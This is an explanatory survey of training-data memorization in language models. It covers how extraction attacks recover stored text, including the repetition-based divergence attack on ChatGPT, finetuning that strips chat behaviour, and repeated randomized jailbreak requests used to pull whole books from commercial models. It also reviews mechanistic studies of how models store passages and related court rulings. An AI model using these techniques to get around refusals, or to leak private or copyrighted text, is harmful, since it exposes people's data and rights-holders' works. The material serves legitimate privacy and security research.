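# What the internal mechanisms of memorization imply for training-data extraction risk

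## Stored text, reachable text and output text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, most of it from the web. The trained model can answer questions or write code, but it can also reproduce some of its training text word for word, such as a software licence or a stranger's phone number. Some researchers study training-data extraction by attacking finished models and measuring how much training text they can recover. Others look inside the model to learn how it stores the text and whether a developer can really delete a passage.

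### How a language model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, chunks that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Multiplying these estimates along a passage gives the probability that the model assigns to the passage as a whole:

Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

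The estimates depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that start out random. During training, a procedure compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The procedure does not distinguish learning English from memorizing a single web page. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that a model would solve the training task perfectly if it had memorized the next token for every opening in its training set.

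Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of many layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer updates the list by adding its output to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state. A layer has two main parts. Its attention heads carry information between positions, so the hidden state at the latest token can draw on those of earlier tokens. Its feed-forward block, or MLP ("multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It passes the hidden state through a wide row of simple units, called neurons, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

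The program generates text by picking a token, appending it and running the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same continuation. Many products instead sample tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage and gives the correct next token a probability of 90% at each step. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while plain sampling reproduces it about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9 to the 50th power is roughly 0.005.

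### What "memorization" can mean

People use "memorization" to mean three different things. This section calls a passage stored text if the weights encode it, reachable text if some input can make the model produce it, and output text if ordinary use produces it. The 50-token passage imagined earlier is stored, and greedy decoding easily produces it, but someone chatting with a model that samples its output may never see it.

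If a model outputs a long and unusual training passage verbatim, and the prompt did not already contain it, then the weights almost certainly encode it. Failure to output the passage is much weaker evidence that the weights do not encode it, because the prompt may have been wrong or too short. Alignment training, the later stage that makes a model follow instructions and refuse some requests, can also keep text from appearing without erasing it.

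Most studies try to measure verbatim memorization, a model's ability to reproduce a long training passage word for word because it was trained on that passage. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives two formal definitions of it, which differ in what the person writing the prompt knows.

- **Discoverable memorization.** Take a training passage and split it into an opening *p* and a continuation *x*. The model has discoverably memorized *x* if it produces *x* when given *p*.
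- **Extractable memorization.** The model has extractably memorized a training passage *x* if an adversary without access to the training data can construct some prompt that makes the model produce *x*.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration of discoverable memorization. The training data contain the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If a tester types the first four words and greedy decoding yields "555-6789", the number counts as memorized with four words of context. (The paper calls this "extractable", but Nasr and colleagues renamed it "discoverable".) An outsider could guess this opening, but most openings in a training set are much harder to guess, which is why the two definitions give different results.

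Nasr and colleagues treat discoverable memorization as an upper bound on what an attacker can get. This bound is practical rather than logical, since the definitions allow an odd prompt to work where the text's true opening fails. The definition of extractable memorization also has a loophole, because a model told to repeat a sentence will usually repeat it, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoid such cases by using only short prompts.

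### The usual test and its blind spot

In the usual test, a researcher takes 100 tokens of training text, feeds the model the first 50 and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues ran the test on roughly 500,000 sequences, with prompts of up to 450 tokens, mainly on GPT-Neo, a family of openly published models. In their data, 50 tokens come to about 25 words, or 127 characters.

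Training on the passages explains most of GPT-Neo's correct completions, and guessing explains a small part. GPT-2, an older family of models trained on a different collection of web text, completed about 6% of the same prompts correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases.

The same experiments show how much the result depends on the length of the prompt. The six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The researchers deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times in the training set, so these shares do not describe the training set as a whole, but the two results can still be compared. Because the model's weights were identical in both runs, much of the text that the short prompt failed to extract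 must already have been stored in them.

Exact matching misses near-copies, including ones that any reader would recognise at once. If a model gets the twelfth token of a song wrong and then recites the rest without error, the attempt counts as a failure. A changed name or a different line break has the same effect. Others had proposed looser definitions that admit close copies, but Nasr and colleagues kept to verbatim matches because these let them search very large datasets. In news articles written after the training data had been collected, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and they doubled that figure to set a safe threshold of 50 tokens. A match of that length is therefore very unlikely to be an accident.

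### The attack on GPT-2

Before these large measurements, the evidence came from manual work. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the largest version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 GB of web text. Its average error on its training text was only about 10% lower than on new text, so it showed little overfitting, the usual symptom of memorization. The prevailing view then was that such models hardly memorize. The attack tested whether GPT-2 had still memorized individual passages, which an average could fail to show.

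*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* describes an attack that generated three sets of 200,000 samples from GPT-2. One set started from an empty prompt, one used extra randomness in the first few tokens, and one started from snippets of web text five to ten tokens long. High probability under GPT-2 was a poor guide to which samples were memorized, because GPT-2 also assigns high probability to repetition such as "I love you" over and over. A better test compared GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model that had probably not learned the passage, or with how well the passage compressed under zlib, an ordinary file-compression program. Text that GPT-2 predicts easily but zlib compresses badly may be memorized.

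The three sets and six ranking methods yielded 1,800 candidates. One author inspected each candidate and searched the web for an exact match, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. These checks confirmed 604 distinct memorized passages, about a third of the candidates. With the best combination of methods, 67% of the candidates were memorized. Most of the passages were news, log files, licences and similar text, but 32 contained contact details, 16 of them for private individuals.

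The six hundred passages extracted from GPT-2's 40 GB of training data are only a loose lower bound on what the model had stored. The team inspected 1,800 of 600,000 samples, which were themselves a small fraction of what the model could write. Memorized passages could also be missed if a web search didn't find them. When Nasr and colleagues later automated the checking on other models, they concluded that verification had been the main bottleneck, because existing attacks were already extracting far more training text than anyone had confirmed. Carlini, Lee and colleagues, who had access to the training data, found that the six-billion-parameter GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of its 825 GB training set. That figure does not transfer to GPT-2, since GPT-J was trained on different data and memorization grows with model size, but it suggests how much a hand count can miss.

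### Two hypotheses about storage

None of these counts reveals how the weights hold the text. There are two main possibilities, and the experiments inside models bear on both.

Memorized text may sit in dedicated components, meaning weights, neurons or attention heads that serve a given passage and do little else. If so, localization (finding those components) should be feasible, and switching them off should delete the passage without harming the model's other abilities. Alternatively, the model may rebuild the passage using the same components that produce any other text, plus small adjustments that lead it to this particular wording. Researchers call this sharing of components entanglement. Under heavy entanglement, removing a passage also damages the model's ordinary writing, and a developer who blocks one route to the passage may leave others open.

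The amount of information a model stores specifically for a passage may well differ from passage to passage. Text extracted from GPT-2 included 128-bit identifiers, which are long strings of effectively random characters. Knowing English doesn't help a model predict one, so the weights must hold nearly all of its content for that string alone. In contrast, any competent model can predict much of a news paragraph, and the information specific to that paragraph lies in the places where a model that had never seen it would make mistakes. In the strict sense, removing a passage means reducing that specific information to the level in a comparable model never trained on the passage, which is a much higher standard than stopping the model from outputting it.

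### Why storage matters without output

Text stored in the weights can matter even if a product never displays it. A company can filter its chatbot's answers or, as Carlini, Lee and colleagues suggest, cap the length of prompts, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without either restriction. An audit that finds nothing offers only limited reassurance, because some passages surface only when the tester already has the training text to prompt with. Even public text can cause harm. A phone number that someone posted as the contact for a software project is a privacy problem when it appears in an unrelated conversation. If the weights themselves count as a copy of a work, distributing the model may infringe copyright even if no user ever asks for the work.

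Courts in Munich and London have reached opposite results on that last point. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, won a case against OpenAI before the Munich regional court in November 2025. The same court later ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a company with a music-generating model. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges in the Suno case held that a model copies a song if one can get the original back out of it. They compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also preserves a work only approximately. Under that reasoning, an inexact copy still counts, so the 50-token test is stricter than the court's.

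In the English case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the photo agency Getty argued before the High Court that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, because making the weights would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a file in the cloud, can be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy at some point, and that these weights never had.

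The two courts considered different facts. Getty conceded that Stable Diffusion stores no copies of its works, so nobody argued otherwise at trial. The legal blog post TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI* quotes the judge as saying there was no evidence that the model had memorized any Getty work. It also quotes expert evidence that the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes. That ratio shows that the model can't store everything, but not whether it stores some works, which is the question that matters to the owner of a particular work. TechnoLlama supports the ruling for a different reason, arguing that copyright law reserves reproduction to the author, not memorization, so a claim should wait for an infringing output.

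The Munich comparison with a JPEG is better than it may look, because a JPEG also does not contain a picture in any plain sense, only a compact description from which software rebuilds one. However, the software that opens a JPEG is separate from the file, whereas in a language model the same weights may both describe the text and rebuild it. The two storage hypotheses disagree about how far the weights do both.

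Neither dispute is over. The OpenAI ruling was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, as the German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026), and the Suno ruling was not yet final. In London, a second High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), gave Getty permission to appeal on all its copyright grounds. The judge called the point novel and said reasonable lawyers may differ on it. The appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' preview of the hearing, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The High Court's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

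## What extraction attacks recover from deployed models

GPT-2 was a base model, trained only to predict text, and anyone could download its weights. Most people now use models that have also gone through alignment training and that run behind a company's website or API (the interface through which other programs send prompts and receive answers). An attacker usually can't see these models' weights or training data. Chat products also wrap every prompt in a conversation, which often prevents an attacker from making the model continue a piece of text. In 2023, alignment training and these limits on access looked like good protection against extraction.

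### ChatGPT in 2023

Nasr and colleagues first tried the GPT-2 method on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They prompted it with random snippets of web text and collected 50 million tokens of output. Only 0.02% of those tokens were part of a 50-token run copied from the web, compared with at least 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that follows instructions but does not hold conversations. The paper's summary that ChatGPT appeared 50 times more private than earlier models seems to rest on gaps of this size. This overstates the general difference, since the smallest model in the comparison, Meta's OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.031%.

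The team then found that a long repetitive task could make ChatGPT stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling raw web pages. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it was training data. Under this "divergence" attack, the model emitted memorized text 150 times as often as before, and about three times as often as its sibling model. The team recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for $200 in API fees. The longest was a website's terms of service, at more than 4,000 characters. Others included complete poems, a bitcoin address and people's contact details. The team checked about 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9% contained some that the model had memorized.

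OpenAI has never published ChatGPT's training data, so the team checked its output against a substitute. They merged four large public training collections into nine terabytes of text, on the reasonable assumption that OpenAI had used many of the same web pages. They indexed this text with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows, which lets a computer find any string quickly. They kept their threshold of 50 matching tokens and excluded mere repetition.

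This check misses many matches. When the team searched for 494 outputs by hand on Google, they found 150 on the web, but only 70 were in the nine terabytes. The budget also limits the count. A statistical extrapolation gave at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but the team distrusted it because the same method had needed far more data to stabilize on an open model. They guessed that the total was a gigabyte of memorized text, assuming that ChatGPT's extraction curve resembles GPT-J's.

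It is less clear why repetition had this effect. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it imitates the marker that separates documents during training, so the model starts afresh as if on a new web page. In a small open LLaMA model, they found that the attention signals for a heavily repeated token came to resemble those for the marker that opens a text. If they are right, the attack worked by switching off the chat behavior, and a fix for the attack would leave the memorized passages in the model.

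### Undoing the chat behavior by finetuning

In a follow-up paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a second attack. They reported that OpenAI had patched the original divergence attack, which had also worked poorly on other models. It failed on GPT-4, and $113 of queries to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro yielded text from just 23 training documents. The new attack used finetuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small dataset. OpenAI sells finetuning as a service, so the attacker needs an account and some data but not the model's weights.

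The team finetuned chat models to return to plain text completion, then prompted them with random snippets. They counted only memorized text that did not appear in the finetuning data. One finetuning set contained ordinary documents from a public collection, and the other contained passages the divergence attack had already extracted from ChatGPT.

| Model | As released | Finetuned on ordinary documents | Finetuned on extracted passages |
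|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama-2-Chat (70 billion parameters) | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

*Share of generated tokens that belong to a memorized 50-token run, over 1,000 outputs per model.*

Finetuning also let the team target particular passages. When they gave the finetuned GPT-3.5 the beginnings of passages they had already extracted but kept out of the finetuning data, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75% of them. Two quite different methods therefore recovered the same text, and blocking one would not have removed that text from the model. The success rate was only about 4% for excerpts from published books, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of those books were in the training data.

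In the Llama row, Llama-2-Chat as released produced no memorized text, while the base model Meta built it from scored 4.11%. The better finetuning attack on the chat model reached only about a third of that rate. An auditor with access only to the chat model would therefore have badly underestimated how much memorized text was in the weights, with or without finetuning.

### Whole books from four commercial models

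Passages of 50 tokens are enough to prove memorization, but copyright disputes depend on longer ones. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. In 2025, US judges ruling in two cases, one about Anthropic's Claude and one about Meta's Llama, found that training on books could be fair use. They also noted that the authors who sued had no compelling evidence that the models reproduced their books.

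In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' ordinary APIs (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The only book text they supplied was a short opening, typically a sentence or two. If the model continued it roughly correctly, they kept asking for more until the model refused, it reached the end or the budget ran out. Gemini and Grok complied directly, but Claude and GPT-4.1 required a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals. For these two, the researchers resubmitted random variations of the request until one succeeded.

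Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is strict. It counts words only in long blocks that match the book in the right order, with at least 100 matching words per block, and divides the total by the length of the book. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the best runs gave:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet:** 95.8%, after 258 jailbreak attempts
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** 76.8%, with no jailbreak
- **Grok 3:** 70.3%, with no jailbreak
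- **GPT-4.1:** 4.0%, after 5,179 jailbreak attempts

Ahmed and colleagues picked most of their thirteen books because an open model had memorized them heavily, yet most of the experiments recovered 10% or less. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, two of them out of copyright. Settings differed between models and each figure comes from a single run, so the team warns against ranking the companies by these figures. GPT-4.1's 4.0% reflects a refusal at the end of the first chapter, and it is unknown how much of the remaining chapters its weights contain.

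The open model was Llama 3.1 70B, one of 17 models with downloadable weights that Cooper and colleagues studied in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which covered 50 books. Because the researchers had the weights, they could control how the model picks its tokens. They used beam search, which tracks several possible continuations at once and keeps the most probable. Given a short opening, the model reproduced the same Harry Potter book in full, almost word for word, with identical output every time. Commercial APIs don't offer that control, and longer answers also ran into the companies' output filters, so differences in access may explain part of the gap between open and commercial models.

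Commercial models also change quickly. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application. The procedure still worked on some of the four systems when the disclosure period ended in December.

### Recall from plot summaries

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started from descriptions of what happens in a book, whereas all the attacks on books so far start from a piece of its text. They finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in a given author's style, a task that a commercial writing assistant might need. Then they gave the models summaries of scenes from books outside the finetuning data. For 30 of the 81 test books, the finetuning data came from other works by the same author. For the other 51, which were by 32 writers other than Haruki Murakami,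 it came entirely from Murakami's novels.

Finetuning on Murakami cannot teach a model the text of *The Hunger Games*, so if the finetuned model outputs pages of that book, it must have learned them in its original training. The experiment can therefore show what the model had already memorized, provided that the measurement detects memorized text.

The main measure is the percentage of a book's words that the model can reproduce in runs of five or more. For each scene the researchers sampled 100 outputs and compared them with the entire book. They marked each word of the book that fell inside a matching run, leaving out phrases that the summary had already given away:

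coverage = 100 × (marked words in the book) ÷ (all words in the book)

Coverage pools thousands of outputs, so a coverage of 50 does not mean that a user could read half the book in one sitting. It also counts fragments that Ahmed and colleagues would have discarded. The percentages from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

Before finetuning, GPT-4o averaged a coverage of 7.4, and its longest verbatim run was 26 words. After finetuning on Murakami, the three models averaged a coverage of 48.5 on the other writers' books. The longest verbatim run was 467 words, from GPT-4o on *The Hunger Games*.

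About 77% of the covered words in the Murakami experiment were in runs of five to nine words, and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that the long runs make up roughly 3% of a typical book. Results varied widely between books. GPT-4o reached a coverage of 92 on *Coraline*, with 69% of the book in runs of more than 50 words. On *The Love Hypothesis*, its coverage was 43, with no run longer than 17 words.

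Liu and colleagues ran two controls to estimate how much of this could be coincidence. Comparing pairs of unrelated books gave an average coverage of 0.9. Comparing a book with the finetuned models' outputs for an unrelated book gave 11.1, which is the more relevant baseline because it includes 100 attempts per scene. GPT-4o's original 7.4 is below that baseline, so memorization isn't needed to explain it.

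Neither control quite matches the real test, because a model writing a scene from a detailed summary will happen to use more of the author's five-word phrases than a model writing about something else. Some of the coverage on a book like *The Love Hypothesis* may therefore reflect a shared scene and genre. Books published after the models' training would be a better baseline. The long runs are much harder to explain this way. The researchers also found almost no correlation between how closely a summary resembled the original and how long the verbatim runs were.

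### What the finetuning seems to unlock

The result did not depend on finetuning on Murakami. When the researchers randomly paired five other training authors with test authors, they got nearly the same coverage for each book. Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in every large training set, worked about as well. But finetuning on machine-written stories, equal in number to the Murakami examples, barely raised coverage of the test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and produced almost no long runs.

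Learning to expand summaries is therefore not enough to produce the effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that finetuning on text from the original training data restores the model's access to what it has stored. This is plausible, but the comparison between Woolf and the synthetic stories uses one test book, and machine-written stories differ from published novels in style as well as in being new to the model. Finetuning on unpublished novels by human writers would show whether the difference comes from style or from the model's earlier training on the text.

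The clearest evidence about alignment training comes from Llama-3.1-405B, because Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. The base model reached coverage of 92.0, with verbatim runs of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning lowered coverage to between 10.5 and 24.5, depending on the book. The low end is about the same as the chance control for other models. Finetuning the instruction-tuned model on Murakami raised coverage back to between 49.7 and 80.3. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the finetuning data were in English.

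This is a fairly clear case of suppression, since Meta's later training hid most of the text under ordinary prompting and finetuning on unrelated novels brought much of it back. Instruction tuning may have erased the text that wasn't recovered, or this kind of finetuning may not reach everything that remains. Coverage alone can't distinguish these explanations.

Extraction tests usually prompt a model with the exact words that precede a passage, but a summary can also trigger verbatim recall. This suggests that the model doesn't store text only as a chain in which each phrase triggers the next. Summaries often trigger the wrong passage. Of GPT-4o's verbatim runs longer than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the summary described, compared with 14% of DeepSeek's. These misplaced passages tended to resemble the prompt in meaning. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*,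 23 different prompts led to the same excerpt.

Liu and colleagues infer that models store text in a web of associations and that plots and authors' names can serve as keys to retrieve it. The models' outputs support the claim about keys, since many different prompts can lead to the same passage. But the outputs don't show whether a model stores the passage in dedicated components or entangled with other things it has learned, because either could produce this behavior.

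The three models could also reproduce largely the same books, and even the same words within them, and their scores per book had correlations of at least 0.90. Books with more ratings on the website Goodreads had higher coverage. Since three companies built these models separately, the pattern suggests that the training data is the main cause. The researchers searched two public web collections for the longest extracted runs and did not find 26% of them on average, even when ignoring capitals and punctuation. All but one of the 81 books appear in known pirated libraries, so the companies may well have trained on complete copies, but this evidence is circumstantial.

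### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed extraction attack is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from ChatGPT and ran the standard completion test on them. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of them, while its sibling model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, completed 75%. The standard test therefore missed more than 90% of the passages that ChatGPT had already produced under attack.

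Even on a base model with public training data, one method finds only part of what another finds. Researchers randomly sampled several hundred billion tokens from GPT-J and compared the output with a list of passages that the usual test had shown to be memorized. The sampling recovered about 35% of those passages, along with 618 memorized sequences that the usual test had missed.

An attack that works well on one model can fail on another for reasons unrelated to how much the model has memorized. The repetitive task that made ChatGPT output training text also makes the open Pythia models stray from the task, but fewer than 0.05% of the attempts end in training text. Yet ordinary sampling from the larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, produced more than a million distinct memorized sequences. Testing that model with only the ChatGPT attack would have suggested that it had memorized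 very little.

An auditor can raise confidence by using several methods and by testing the base model if the developer releases it. But a researcher needs to work with the weights to establish that a passage is absent or to find the components that store it, ideally in a model whose training data are known.

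## Why more capable models memorize more

Within a family of models that share a design and training data, larger models almost always reproduce more of their training text. Researchers measured this pattern before anyone could explain it. They first had to rule out the possibility that larger models are just better at predicting text in general.

### Measurements by model size

In GPT-Neo models, Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of correctly completed passages by 19 percentage points. The four models, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, fit this trend almost exactly. Duplicated text was overrepresented in the sample, so the 19 points describe the trend across model sizes, not the share of all training text at risk.

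GPT-2, which was trained on different text, served as a control for how many passages a model could complete by guessing. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for GPT-Neo, and larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. If skill alone explained the completions, GPT-2's score should also have risen with size.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer control. It tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's training cutoff and 5,000 from entries dated after it. Given 50 tokens of context, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the 10-token matches on older passages could be guesses. It produced the next 50 tokens exactly for 0.74% of the older passages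 and for a single newer one, which turned out not to be new to the model. General skill therefore explains many of the 10-token matches but almost none of the 50-token matches.

An attacker can also extract more text from larger models, but the amount grows more slowly than model size. Nasr and colleagues prompted nine open models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each model, and counted the distinct 50-token sequences that matched the training data.

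| Family | Smaller model | Larger model | Growth in parameters | Growth in distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 365,479 (1.3 billion) | 591,475 (6 billion) | 4.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Pythia | 811,384 (1.4 billion) | 1,281,172 (6.9 billion) | 4.9 times | 1.6 times |
| Pythia, deduplicated data | 837,582 (1.4 billion) | 1,313,758 (6.9 billion) | 4.9 times | 1.6 times |
| RedPajama-INCITE | 1,596,928 (3 billion) | 2,899,995 (7 billion) | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

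*Distinct memorized 50-token sequences in a billion tokens of output, with each model's parameter count in brackets.*

These counts depend on how much text the models generate. The small Pythia model was ahead of the largest GPT-Neo model at first, but it began to repeat itself sooner, and GPT-Neo overtook it when the team generated far more.

### Training with and without a passage

Comparisons between finished models can't separate a model's size from its skill. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) separated them by continuing the training of Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout training). From one checkpoint, they trained a control model on the original data and a treatment model on the same data with new passages replacing some of the examples at regular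 intervals. The new passages were 100 stretches of web text, each 256 tokens long and more recent than Pythia's training data. They also made a shuffled version of each passage, with the same tokens in random order. They then measured the longest stretch that a model could continue word for word.

Later checkpoints, which predict ordinary text better, memorized longer stretches after the same number of exposures. Extra capacity can't explain this, because the checkpoints had the same number of parameters. Memorization also increased with model size. The model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized more than the one with 160 million, even though it was trained on each passage 20 times and the smaller model 40 times.

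Models generally memorized less of the shuffled passages. If a model only needed a rare string of tokens as a label for retrieving the rest, shuffled text should have been easier to memorize, since it is full of rare combinations. Yet later checkpoints also memorized longer stretches of shuffled text, where knowing grammar or subject matter helps little.

### Patching one model into the other

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the treatment model reproduces a passage. This technique copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to check whether the output changes. They first replaced the hidden state at one position in the prompt with one from unrelated text. Many of the memorized tokens did not depend on the prompt, although all of them should have if the prompt retrieved a complete record of the passage. For example, a closing parenthesis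 depended on the opening one, and the object of a verb depended on the verb.

Next they patched from the treatment model into the control model, using the 160-million-parameter pair. They examined 2,000 tokens from 120 passages that the treatment model had memorized. The control model had never seen these passages but correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens, which they excluded. For the remaining tokens, copying the treatment model's internal states into one layer of the control model could make it produce the next memorized token or two, but almost never four in a row.

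The team then asked how much of this effect required the treatment model's own weights. In one version, they gave the control model the output of the treatment model's MLP. In another, they gave it only the input to that MLP, and the control model computed the output with its own weights. If *p* is the share of cases in which the control model produced the memorized token, the measure is

R = (p with input copied − p with neither copied) ÷ (p with output copied − p with neither copied)

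An R of 100% would mean that the control model's MLP worked just as well as the treatment model's. In most layers R was above 50%, both for MLPs and for attention. In a few early layers it was only about 30%, so these layers probably hold more of the passage-specific information.

This is good evidence of entanglement, but it doesn't mean that general-purpose components store half of each passage. The copied input already contains any information about the passage that the treatment model's earlier layers added, and the control model's MLP may only be doing routine processing on it.

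### Why a better predictor has less to store

The control model's success on a quarter of the tokens is consistent with the GPT-2 result, in which general skill was enough to complete only 6% of the passages. The first figure counts tokens and the second counts whole passages. A model that has never seen a news paragraph can still predict the end of a common phrase, but to reproduce the paragraph it must get every token right, which requires passage-specific information for the tokens that general skill can't predict.

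Suppose a model gets each of 50 tokens right with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. It reproduces the whole passage about 8% of the time (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). At 0.99 per token, it succeeds about 61% of the time, so a small gain on each token makes the model much more likely to reproduce the whole passage.

The saving in storage can also be measured in bits, since specifying a token to which a model assigns probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If a model that has never seen the passage gives each correct token a probability of one quarter, the 50 tokens take 100 bits to specify. A better model that gives each a probability of one half has only 50 bits to store, so it may need fewer exposures to memorize the passage.

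### Learning to memorize

Better prediction can't be the whole explanation, because later checkpoints also memorized more shuffled text. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on 100,000 random 100-bit sequences instead of text. Some sequences appeared far more often than others. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits.

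Larger models still needed fewer exposures. When the team switched to a fresh set of random sequences partway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single exposure. The models had become better at memorizing in general, which the team calls meta-memorization.

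In the one-layer models, the attention heads learned to pass on information that identifies the sequence, and the MLP stored the sequences. The team tested this by combining the MLP from before the switch with the attention heads from the end of training. The combined model recalled the old sequences better than chance, whereas the fully retrained model had forgotten them. But these models learned only the sequences, so the two roles may be much less clearly separated in a language model.

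### Forgetting during training

A model also has to retain a passage while it trains on other text. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how different training updates affect Pythia's error on particular passages. Their main measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change an update makes to the weights and the change that would most improve the prediction of the passage. An update with positive alignment helps the model predict the passage, while one with negative alignment partly undoes what the model has learned about it.

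In the one-billion-parameter model, updates from other training data were negatively aligned with memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training set, from very early in training until the end. For memorized passages with five or fewer occurrences, alignment stayed near zero. Other text therefore seems to keep overwriting the more frequent passages, and repetition restores them, while the rare ones need little restoring. This overwriting is weaker in larger models, which would let them retain more even if they learned no faster.

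Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models memorize random bits faster, but Eichin and colleagues did not find that larger Pythia models memorize faster. Their analysis uses only 32 passages of each kind per model. It simulates updates at saved checkpoints and leaves out momentum, the part of each update that carries over from earlier ones. Because of these limitations, the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

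### Private data and single exposures

Rare passages matter most for privacy. A software licence may occur thousands of times in a training set, but someone's home address may occur only once. Removing duplicates should protect most of these details if memorization takes many exposures, but not if a few are enough.

Huang and colleagues doubt that models memorize passages after one exposure. They inserted a passage once and tracked the model over 200 training steps. With 128 examples per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce about 12 tokens of the passage at best, and about 5 tokens of a shuffled passage. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, which dilute each example's effect further.

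They also inspected memorized passages that appeared to be rare. Of these, 54% followed a template and 21% were variants of other text, for instance with different spacing or punctuation. The rest continued a pattern, such as a number sequence, or combined common phrases. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had seen the passage could already complete it.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, reached a similar view using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They trained image-style classifiers to sort passages using only the models' attention patterns. The classifiers could separate passages a model had to recall from those it could largely guess from the prompt, but they were much worse at identifying rarely repeated passages as a separate group.

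Eichin and colleagues' rare but memorized passages are less of a contradiction than they seem. Five occurrences still count as repetition, and a count of exact copies misses the variants that Huang and colleagues found. The near-zero alignment would also make sense if the model could guess much of a rare passage, because there would be little specific information to overwrite.

These results are only partly reassuring for private data. The experiments make it unlikely that a model of up to about 7 billion parameters memorizes an arbitrary long passage after one exposure, but they don't test the much larger models now in use. Also, a phone number is short and may sit in a familiar template, so the model has only a few digits to store. An address that seems to occur once may have near-copies on other pages.

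### Starting and continuing a recitation

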